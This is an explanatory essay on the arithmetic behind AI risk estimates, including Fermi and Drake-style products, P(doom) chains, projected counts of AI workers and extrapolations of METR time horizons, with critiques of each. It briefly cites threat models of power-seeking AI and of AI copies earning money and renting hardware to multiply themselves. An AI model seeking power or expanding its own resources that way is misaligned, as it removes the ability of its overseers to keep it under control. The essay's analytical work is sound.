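# Simple Scenario Arithmetic for AI Risk: How a Few Assumed Numbers Produce an Urgent Result, and How Easily the Result Changes

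## What a small risk calculation contains

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence often rest on a few lines of arithmetic. Nobody can estimate the frequency of AI catastrophes from past records, as an insurer does for house fires, so a writer who wants a number splits the question into a few quantities, gives each a plausible value, perhaps assumes that some of them grow, and multiplies. The result is a number of accidents per year, a date, or a probability of human extinction, and it looks either urgent or negligible.

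A small risk calculation is a model with a few assumed inputs and one short formula, which its author uses to illustrate how large a risk is or how soon it arrives. An input is any value the author must supply, whether it comes from measurement, expert estimates, or a guess. The formula turns the inputs into a result. The author then draws a claim from the result, such as "so governments should act this year", and this step isn't arithmetic. Readers can check the multiplication in a minute, but the inputs and the claim take much longer to check, and most of the mistakes can go unnoticed there.

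### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that companies around the world run AI agents one billion times a year. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on a computer with little supervision.) Suppose that in 1% of those runs the agent has the power to do serious damage, for instance because it can move large sums of money or change the settings of a power station. And suppose that one in a million of these powerful runs goes badly wrong. All three numbers are invented. The formula is:

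serious incidents a year = agent runs × share of runs with power to do serious damage × failure rate per such run

= 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.000001 = 10

The first multiplication gives ten million powerful runs a year, and the second gives ten serious incidents. Ten is an average, so a particular year could bring six or fifteen. The formula doesn't include a human baseline for judging whether ten is a lot. People doing the same ten million jobs might cause two serious incidents a year, or two hundred. The formula also counts every serious incident equally, so a lost payroll adds as much to the total as a regional blackout.

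The third input must be the failure rate among powerful runs, not among all runs. It is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one event given that another has occurred. Using the wrong rate is an easy mistake, and checking the arithmetic would not catch it. Suppose the figure of one in a million came from the logs of all billion runs, nearly all of them harmless office work, and powerful runs fail ten times as often as the average. The right answer is then 100 incidents a year, even though every number in the original calculation came from a credible source.

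### What multiplication does to errors

If the result is a product, R = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, then a 10% increase in any one factor increases R by 10%. The example gives 11 incidents if the number of runs rises to 1.1 billion, or if the runs stay at one billion and the share with power rises to 1.1%.

Errors in several factors multiply. If the true value of each of the three inputs is 10% above the assumed one, the true result is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331 times as large, or about 13 incidents a year, which is a tolerable error. But tenfold errors are quite ordinary in guesses about new technology. If each true value is ten times the assumed one, the result is 10,000 incidents a year, and if each is a tenth of the assumed one, the result is one incident in a hundred years.

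In a pure product, the same percentage change in any input has the same effect on the result, so no input matters more because of its place in the formula. But some inputs are better known than others. Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. It is most useful when the author varies each input across the range they can't rule out. The ranges below are again invented.

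| Input changed (the others stay fixed) | Range tried | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs a year | 800 million to 1.2 billion | 8 to 12 |
| Share of runs with power to do serious damage | 0.5% to 2% | 5 to 20 |
| Failure rate per such run | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 100 |

Given these ranges, a study of how often powerful runs fail could change the answer a lot, but a better count of agent runs would hardly help.

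### Fermi estimates and the Drake equation

Physicists have long used this method. Enrico Fermi watched the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, dropped scraps of paper as the blast passed, and used the distance they travelled to estimate the explosion at 10 kilotons of TNT. The accepted value is now 21 kilotons. Teachers still set "Fermi problems". The usual example is estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago by multiplying guesses about population, pianos and working hours.

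Such estimates are more accurate than one might expect because guesses that are too high partly offset guesses that are too low. Suppose nine factors are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction. The typical error of the product grows with the square root of the number of factors, so it is 2 to the power of 3, a factor of 8. If all nine guesses err in the same direction, the error is 2 to the power of 9, a factor of 512. The method therefore depends on the guesses having no shared bias, which is hard to achieve when one person supplies every input and already has a view about the answer. Unlike most AI estimates, the Chicago estimate can also be checked, by counting the piano tuners.

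The closer ancestor of calculations about AI risk is the Drake equation. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake was preparing a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and he needed an agenda. He wrote down everything one would have to know to predict how hard the search would be, and noticed that the items, multiplied together, gave the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, write the equation as

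N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of those stars with planets, n_e the number of habitable planets per such star, f_l the fraction of those planets where life arises, f_i the fraction of those where life becomes intelligent, f_c the fraction of intelligent civilisations that others could detect, and L the number of years they stay detectable.

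Drake and his colleagues supplied educated guesses: one star a year, 0.2 to 0.5 for planets, one to five habitable planets, 1 for life, 1 for intelligence, 0.1 to 0.2 for detectability, and between 1,000 and 100 million years for L. The lowest values give N = 20, and the highest give 50 million. Most of that gap comes from L, which varies by a factor of 100,000, while the other inputs together contribute a factor of 25. By setting two inputs to 1, the group assumed that every habitable planet produces life and that all such life becomes intelligent. Readers can easily forget that these are guesses, because multiplying by 1 doesn't change the result.

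Opinions of the equation differ accordingly. Sandberg and colleagues quote Jill Tarter, an astronomer who spent her career on the search, who called it "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance", and Steven J. Dick, who complained that it had given values eight orders of magnitude apart and that each scientist seemed to bring prejudices to it. Both descriptions are fair. The factors showed astronomers what they would need to find out, but the product was not a measurement.

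In both the Drake equation and AI risk calculations, people usually enter a single value (a point estimate) for each uncertain input. Sandberg and his two colleagues object that anyone who does this implicitly claims "complete certainty about all the parameters", even if the surrounding text is full of caveats. The alternative is to give each input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from every range, multiplies the draws, records the answer, and repeats this many thousands of times. This produces a spread of results instead of one. Sandberg and his colleagues used this method to rework the Drake equation.

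### Four forms of the arithmetic

Most small calculations about AI risk take one of four forms. The first is a growing product. The agent example becomes one if the number of runs, or the agents' powers, increases every year. When several inputs rise together, their product rises faster than any of them. The second form assumes steady growth and calculates when it will cross a threshold. If a capability doubles every six months and would be dangerous at 64 times its present level, it will reach that level after six doublings, or three years.

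Another form of calculation repeats a small chance many times. If the chance of catastrophe in each year is 1%, given that none has happened before (this yearly chance is called the hazard), the chance of getting through 50 years without one is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The chance of a catastrophe in that period is therefore about 40%. The remaining form is a chain of conditional probabilities, used when disaster requires several steps. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Four steps at 50% each give a little over a 6% chance of disaster.

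A chain of this sort is a conjunctive model, because every condition has to hold. The disaster can therefore be no more probable than the least probable condition. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a conjunctive model with six premises. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the AI safety researcher Nate Soares as someone who thinks about AI risk this way. The entry describes both models as simplifications, since real disasters can combine the two.

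The output of such a chain is often called P(doom), a person's or a model's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. One widely used wording comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording sets no deadline, whereas Carlsmith's figure covers only catastrophes before 2070 from AI systems that seek power. The two numbers measure different things, so a difference between them need not be a disagreement.

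Researchers' answers vary widely even when the question is worded identically. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered that question gave probabilities between 0% and 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a writer citing "what AI researchers think" can triple the figure by using the mean instead of the median.

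### Illustrating, finding the input that matters, and predicting

People use small risk calculations for at least three purposes, and the same ten incidents a year can serve any of them.

An author may use a small risk calculation to illustrate a mechanism. The agent example shows that a failure rate that sounds negligible can still produce a steady supply of accidents when the number of runs is enormous, and it hardly matters for this purpose whether the answer is ten or forty. If the author wants to find out which input matters, the useful result is the sensitivity table rather than the estimate of ten. Prediction is much more demanding. Someone who predicts about ten serious incidents next year needs evidence for every input, a reason to think the formula leaves out nothing important, and a definition of "serious" clear enough for others to check the forecast afterwards.

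Most disputes begin when a reader mistakes an illustration for a prediction. The critic objects that nobody has any evidence for one in a million, and the author replies that the numbers were only illustrative. That reply is sometimes fair, but not if the author has also used the result of ten to argue that the problem is urgent, because the author is then using the number as a prediction without meeting the standard for one.

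*The Limits to Growth*, which a group of academics published in 1972 for the Club of Rome, used a computer model to show how delayed feedback between a few large quantities could end in a collapse of world population. The book warned that its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year, but critics attacked them as forecasts. The critics misread the book, but it had invited the misreading by describing the model as developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers without making clear what that use was.

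Carlsmith takes more care than most. He gives numbers because readers cannot tell whether they disagree with a phrase like "significant risk". He put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, but wrote that his numbers "should be held very lightly" and that his main hope was to lay out the arguments for debate, not to push a specific figure. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10% with the same six premises, which suggests that readers should take the warning literally. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* builds an interactive probabilistic model on those premises, partly so that people on different sides can talk to each other more easily. This is a good use of the calculation, because two people who enter their own values can at least discover which premise they disagree about.

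*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) argues that models that don't predict are still worth having, and lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build one, such as exposing the main uncertainties and disciplining policy debate. Epstein points out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but with hidden assumptions. Writing the model down lets others change an assumption and see what follows. He adds that plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although it can't predict when and where the next one will happen. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009), a reply in the same journal, objects that this undervalues prediction and goes against centuries of scientific practice.

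The reply is somewhat persuasive when applied to small risk calculations. Plate tectonics can't predict when an earthquake will happen, but it does predict where earthquakes should cluster and how fast the continents should move, and geologists have confirmed both predictions. The result of multiplying guessed inputs has passed no such test. Epstein's defence shows that writing the guesses down is better than leaving them in someone's head, but it gives no reason to believe the result.

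The formula is a guess too, like the inputs. Doubt about whether a model has the right parts and the right formula, as opposed to the right values, is called structural uncertainty. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to estimate a probability of extinction, and they warn that one universal multiplication of capability, autonomy, access and other factors would hide important differences between the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A factor near zero brings the whole product near zero, so a formula that multiplies by autonomy would show almost no danger from a system that does little on its own. Yet, as they note, people can cause severe harm by misusing such a system. The agent example has the same gap, because its ten incidents are all failures by agents. The count leaves out cases where somebody deliberately sets an agent to do damage and the agent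 works perfectly.

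## Multiplying several rising quantities

The ten serious incidents in the invented agent example are a figure for a single year. To project it forward, the author also has to supply a growth factor for each input, meaning the number by which it multiplies each year: 3 if it triples, 0.5 if it halves. Growth factors combine in the same way as the inputs:

incidents after t years = 10 × (growth in runs × growth in powerful share × growth in failure rate)^t

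Suppose the number of runs quadruples every year, the powerful share doubles, and the failure rate stays flat. The number of incidents, which is the product of the three, then grows by a factor of 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 a year, so ten incidents become 80 after one year, 640 after two, and 5,120 after three. If runs instead grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and the powerful share by 1.3, while the failure rate falls each year to 0.4 of its previous value, incidents grow by a factor of only 2.5 × 1.3 × 0.4 = 1.3 a year, and ten become 22 after three years.

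| | Today | After three years, fast set | After three years, slow set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs a year | 1 billion | 64 billion | 15.6 billion |
| Share with power to do serious damage | 1% | 8% | 2.2% |
| Failure rate per such run | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 15.6 million |
| Serious incidents a year | 10 | 5,120 | 22 |

A reader who heard the argument for only one set would probably find it reasonable. Someone defending the fast set could say that agents are getting cheaper, so firms will use them for jobs nobody bothered to automate before. They could add that managers will give agents access to payments because it saves more work, and that people will give better agents harder jobs, so the failure rate won't fall. The argument for the slow set is that large firms buy software slowly, security departments restrict permissions after the first expensive accident, and developers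 fix the most common failures.

The two results differ by a factor of 233. The failure rate accounts for a factor of 16, the number of runs for 4, and the powerful share for 3.6. Using the falling failure rate in the fast set gives 328 incidents. This mixed case may be more coherent than the other two, since firms are more willing to give powers to agents that rarely fail. An author who guesses each growth factor separately will miss such links.

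An error in one of today's values changes every year's answer by the same percentage, but errors in growth factors compound. If the growth factor for runs is 10% higher than assumed, the answer is 33% higher after three years and 2.6 times as large after ten. Some inputs also can't keep growing. A share that doubles every year from 1% passes 100% in the seventh year, so the fast set becomes impossible then, though this doesn't affect a three-year projection.

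### Three published counts of AI workers

Several well-known arguments use similar arithmetic to count AI systems that could do a person's intellectual work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) multiplies two growth factors. The first is for the efficiency of inference, which means running a model after its training. Companies charge for inference by the token, a word or piece of a word. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a model with a better score on a general-knowledge test cost about $0.04. The paper converts this 500-fold drop into a growth factor of about 10 a year. (The factor would be 8 if the drop were spread over three full years, and 15 over the 2.3 years that had actually passed.) The second factor is for the computing power available for inference, which the paper estimates grows 2.5-fold a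 year, based on the stock of Nvidia chips and the revenue of AI companies. Multiplying 10 by 2.5 gives 25, so the number of copies that companies could run at a fixed level of ability grows 25-fold every year.

Holden Karnofsky's earlier calculation, in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, is simpler because it uses a single division instead of growth factors. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and that running a copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky treated this as several hundred million copies working for a year each, equal to about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money and rent hardware to run more copies.

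He took both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but he did not use its central values. His figure for the computing power needed to run the AI was a tenth of the central estimate, and his figure for training it was near the 30th percentile of one of the report's estimates. He explained that he wanted a scenario in which the AI arrives early, around 2036, and that the central values would give more copies. But changing only the running figure to its central value cuts the answer to about 30 million. The result also becomes more alarming if human-level AI is assumed to be harder to train, because its owner would then have more computing power to run copies afterwards.

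80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* starts with 10 million digital workers. Each year, better algorithms have roughly tripled the number of models a given stock of chips can run. If AI systems that do AI research make three years of such progress in one, the number of workers grows by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, reaching 270 million a year later. Chip production then doubles, bringing the total to 540 million.

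The factor of 27 depends mostly on the exponent, which is the number of years of progress assumed to fit into one. Two years would give 90 million workers. Ten years, which Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought considers possible, would give 590 billion. 80,000 Hours notes that the tripling describes the efficiency of training, and that many experts only expect inference to improve at a similar rate. It also suggests that these workers could raise the world's effective number of scientists 100-fold, but there are about 10 million scientists, so 540 million AI workers would give a 55-fold rise.

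### How 25 a year became "500x faster"

MacAskill and Moorhouse then write that AI cognitive labour is "growing more than 500x faster than total human cognitive labour". A footnote compares 25-fold growth with growth of at most 4% a year in the number of human researchers, and gives a ratio of 600. They don't show the division, but 25-fold growth is an increase of 2,400%, and 2,400 ÷ 4 = 600. If the number of researchers grew by 5% a year, the ratio would be 480. Another entry in their tables fits the same method, where they call fivefold growth 100 times faster than human growth (400 ÷ 4 = 100).

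Dividing one percentage growth rate by another gives a result that depends on the length of the period, even when the underlying growth is the same. Growth of 25-fold a year is equivalent to 30.8% a month, and 4% a year is about 0.33% a month, so AI effort grows 94 times faster than human effort when measured monthly. Over a decade, the same annual rates multiply AI effort by 95 trillion and raise human effort by 48%, so AI effort grows 200 trillion times faster when measured by the decade.

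Logarithmic growth rates avoid this. The natural logarithm of 25 is 3.22 and that of 1.04 is 0.039, a ratio of 82. With 5% human growth, the ratio is 66. Doubling times also give a ratio of 82 at 4% human growth, because AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 17.7 years. These ratios compare speeds better than the figure of 600, which correctly describes how many times as much new effort AI would add over a year if AI and human effort were equal on 1 January.

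The choice of measure matters more for a second claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that total research effort, human and AI together, would still grow far faster than before "even if current rates of AI progress slow by a factor of 100x". If this means dividing the annual growth rate by 100, 2,400% becomes 24%. If human and AI effort start out equal, the total would then grow by 14% in the first year, and the claim holds. The more natural reading is that progress takes 100 times as long, so the 25-fold increase that now takes a year would take a century. That is 3.3% a year, which is slower than the growth of human research, so the claim fails.

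Both readings assume that AI has already matched total human research effort. Before then, AI effort is small, so even fast growth in it adds little to the total, and a slowdown of this size would also delay the point at which AI catches up. Growth of 24% a year would also be too slow to support the paper's main conclusion, that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in a decade. The two researchers estimate that this requires total effort to double roughly every year. That still leaves a comfortable margin, since AI effort could slow by a factor of 4.6, from doubling every 2.6 months to doubling every 12, before the conclusion was in danger. The web version, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), keeps the 100-fold claim but adds that scaling up models might well bring less and less impressive results.

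### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The larger of the two factors behind the 25 is the tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, which MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from prices. They link to a16z, a venture capital firm, which found that the lowest price of a model at each of two levels of a general-knowledge test fell roughly tenfold a year. Other estimates differ widely.

Epoch AI, a research institute, used data from April 2023 to March 2025 to track the price per token of reaching set scores on six standard tests. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, so the institute was less sure that they would persist.

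*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. Recent reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per question. The cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate was 5.3 for science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 for competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). It was 4.7 for software engineering, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost there may not have fallen at all.

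Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built something closer to a consumer price index. Zhu estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores, then measured how list prices changed across all models on sale, holding capability constant. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the price per token fell by about 40% a year, so a dollar bought about 1.67 times as much each year. All of the fall came in 2025. From January to July 2026 the index rose by about 5%, with an interval that includes zero, so whether a writer finds a steep decline or none depends on the window they choose. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, though the paper also reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026) that the cost of completing tasks fell thirteenfold a year.

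These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI followed the cheapest model that passes a fixed mark. That price drops quickly because many small, cheap models now match GPT-4's 2023 performance. Zhu's index also covers the top of the market, where new models enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. Method doesn't explain the whole difference, because when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price still fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level chosen. The periods differ as well. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law (2026)* reports a different quantity, a 600-fold fall in list price between GPT-3 in June 2020 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is a factor of 3.9 a year, with no adjustment for the later model being far better.

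Combining these estimates with the same growth of 2.5 in computing power gives very different populations.

| Source of the efficiency figure | Efficiency gain a year | Growth in copies a year | Copies after three years, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4-level science questions | 40 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10 | 25 | 15,625 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5 | 12.5 | 1,953 |
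| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3 | 7.5 | 422 |
| Zhu, all models on sale | 1.67 | 4.2 | about 70 |

### Counting the same gain twice

The population calculation needs the number of copies a given amount of computing power can run. Price is only a proxy for this, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits. MacAskill and Moorhouse count better chips again in their second factor, since one of their derivations of the 2.5 multiplies a doubling of spending by 1.35 for the extra computing power each dollar buys.

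Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaving sellers little room for large profits. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. With that input, the number of copies grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 25-fold, and after three years there are 37 times fewer copies. This row of the table suits the purpose best, but its rate may be too low for very capable systems. In the highest band of scores on the science questions, the cost of running the benchmark fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

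MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a theoretical argument for the tenfold figure. Effective training of AI models, which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms, improves about tenfold a year, and they say that doubling it roughly halves the cost of inference. In a footnote, they cite a study of a simple board game in which the trade-off is roughly one for one, but for language models they derive a rule that running a model twice as efficiently takes four times as much effective training. Under that rule, a tenfold gain in training improves inference by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), which is close to the estimate from open-weight models.

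Double counting can also occur when an author applies one improvement to both quantity and quality. Better algorithms make it possible to run the same model with less compute, or a smarter model with the same compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as a choice and allow for a mix. 80,000 Hours uses the full 27-fold gain to multiply the number of workers, then adds that they would also be smarter, by more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The same gain can provide some of both, but not the full amount of each.

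### Bottlenecks and unequal copies

For the conclusion about a century in a decade, however, the dispute over prices matters less than one might expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume that doubling the researchers doubles the progress. They use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ to 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β to 2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For progress to become ten times faster at once, S must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. To sustain that pace for a decade, S must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29. The product is about 620, so they put the required increase in research effort at 600-fold over ten years.

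Even the lowest growth rate in the price table, a factor of 4.2 a year, gives more than a millionfold increase if it continues for ten years after AI reaches parity with human researchers. Whether a century of progress happens in that decade therefore depends much less on which row is used than on whether parity arrives, whether growth continues that long, and whether AI research effort turns into technology.

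Research involves more than thinking, since laboratories also have to run experiments, grow cells, and wait for patients in drug trials. If such steps take half of a research project's time and can't be shortened, unlimited AI labour would at most double the project's speed. For a tenfold speed-up, the steps that can't be shortened must take no more than a tenth of the project's current time. Multiplying growth factors leaves out limits like this, because a large enough factor in a product can always make up for a small one.

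MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance rapidly even if medicine made no progress. They also argue that AI researchers would reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put enormous effort into designing the best ones, and that investors would pay for more laboratories. To be cautious, they raise the required increase in AI effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

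The point about experimental design is the strongest, because it challenges the assumption that nothing can shorten the physical steps. The extra tenfold allowance is weaker. It helps if physical constraints only make AI labour less productive, but if they limit how fast research can go, extra thinking won't speed it up. And a century of progress mostly in mathematics and software would be very different from the twentieth century readers have in mind, which produced antibiotics and jet aircraft.

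A copy may also be worth less than a researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort rises in line with the number of copies, but acknowledge room for disagreement. In the web version, they also warn that high scores on science questions don't show that a model could replace a scientist, since such tests leave out long series of tasks and knowledge that is hard to write down. Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and the same blind spots, so a million of them could duplicate far more work than a million people would. As evidence on the other side, the paper cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers to later recruits being less able. Copies of a model don't get less able as their number grows.

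The starting population is uncertain too. 80,000 Hours supports its 10 million with an estimate that OpenAI had enough computing power in 2025 to run about seven million GPT-5-level workers. But the first system that can do a researcher's whole job could be much more expensive to run. Although a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. 80,000 Hours concedes in a note that larger future models could reduce the number of workers. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing power, the 10 million would become 100,000, and the same 27-fold growth would end at 2.7 million instead of 270 million.

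## Turning a growth rate into a date

A growth rate becomes a date once somebody names a threshold. A claim such as "AI agents will manage a month of skilled work by early 2027" needs three inputs: the level today, the threshold, and the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. (A yearly growth factor serves equally well, since 25-fold growth in AI copies is the same thing as a doubling time of 2.6 months.) If today's level is L and the doubling time is d, the level after a time t is L × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to the threshold M and solving for t gives the crossing time:

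t = d × log₂(M / L)

The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by today's level. A threshold at eight times today's level is three doublings away, and one at a thousand times today's level is only about ten.

If the true starting level is half the assumed one, the quantity needs one extra doubling, so the date moves back by one doubling time, however far off the threshold is. An error in the doubling time causes a delay that grows with the time to the threshold. If doublings take 20% longer than assumed, the delay is about five months for a threshold expected in two years and two years for one expected in ten.

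### A working month, from METR's time horizons

Many AI forecasts take their inputs from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR has about 230 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it timed skilled people on most of them. Each model tries each task several times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

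METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by twelve), which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, each fitted to a different span of models. The starting level is also uncertain, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The table gives the month in which the horizon would reach 167 hours, counting from 5 February 2026.

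| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Starting at 5 hours | Starting at 12 hours | Starting at 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

In the middle column, changing only the year in which the trend begins moves the date by 13 months. The short window is better suited to a forecast of a year or so, because it covers the methods that companies use now. But it includes few models, so one year of unusually fast progress can look like a lasting trend.

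The choice of tasks matters too. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend line became steeper because METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This would bring the projected date for a working month forward from October to June 2027 without any change in the AI systems.

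### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

In March METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated the horizons of recent models. METR (2026) reports that the fix lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the January 2027 date by 29 days. The figure of 12 hours already includes the fix. The three doubling times predate it and should lengthen slightly, because the fix lowered the newest horizons most. On the new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, which is six doublings longer. Subtracting a third of a doubling from that rise lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to about 94, which adds less than three weeks to the wait.

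Other defensible choices have larger effects. METR found that leaving out its public tasks cuts the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Also allowing for errors in the human times cuts it to 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR is very unsure about that adjustment. That is less than half the headline figure, but using it delays the fastest date by only three and a half months.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is as expected, because making every horizon too long by the same factor raises the trend line without changing its slope. Errors that grow with the length of the task are more dangerous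 because they do change the slope. For example, METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler notes that the public data can't rule this out.

More fundamentally, doublings may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the easy range during 2024, so the 89-day trend includes some easy doublings, but these don't explain most of its speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range in early 2025, with a horizon of about an hour, and Opus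 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later, a doubling roughly every hundred days.

### A threshold beyond the end of the ruler

METR has no task longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, it has human timings for only five and relies on estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A horizon of 167 hours is about ten times that limit, so METR's suite might not show in January 2027 whether the forecast was right.

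Newer evidence is less direct. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), concludes that public models are improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, but that these skills are becoming harder to measure. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into hours and estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The three trends in the table predict horizons of about 109, 54 and 33 hours by mid-November 2026. If Todd's figure refers to 50% success, it fits the slowest trend best. But his conversion comes from older models with much shorter horizons, so the estimate is weak evidence against the faster trends.

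In a January post for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors had already complained that many people overstate the precision of time horizons and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

So far the doubling time has stayed constant. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d, the total time for all the doublings, including the first, is

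d + 0.9d + 0.81d + 0.729d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

Infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 89 days, the horizon becomes infinite 890 days after February 2026, in July 2028. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If the best model had begun with a horizon of 12 seconds instead of 12 hours, the horizon would still become infinite in July 2028, and it would pass a working month in January of that year. With a constant doubling time of 89 days, a model starting from 12 seconds wouldn't pass a working month until November 2029.

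The input that matters is now the rate at which the doubling time shortens, rather than the level. In the table below, the horizon is 12 hours on 5 February 2026 and the first doubling takes 89 days.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | February 2027 | August 2028 | never |
| Same length | January 2027 | November 2027 | never |
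| 5% shorter | December 2026 | August 2027 | December 2030 |
| 10% shorter | November 2026 | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 20% shorter | October 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

The dates for a working month all fall within about four and a half months of each other. A twofold error in the starting level would shift them by about five weeks to four months, depending on the curve, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extends more than twofold in both directions. Measurements made before the crossing therefore can't distinguish these curves, yet the dates in the last column range from April 2027 to never. The choice between 5% and 10% affects the result more than any other choice in the calculation, and there is almost no data to guide it.

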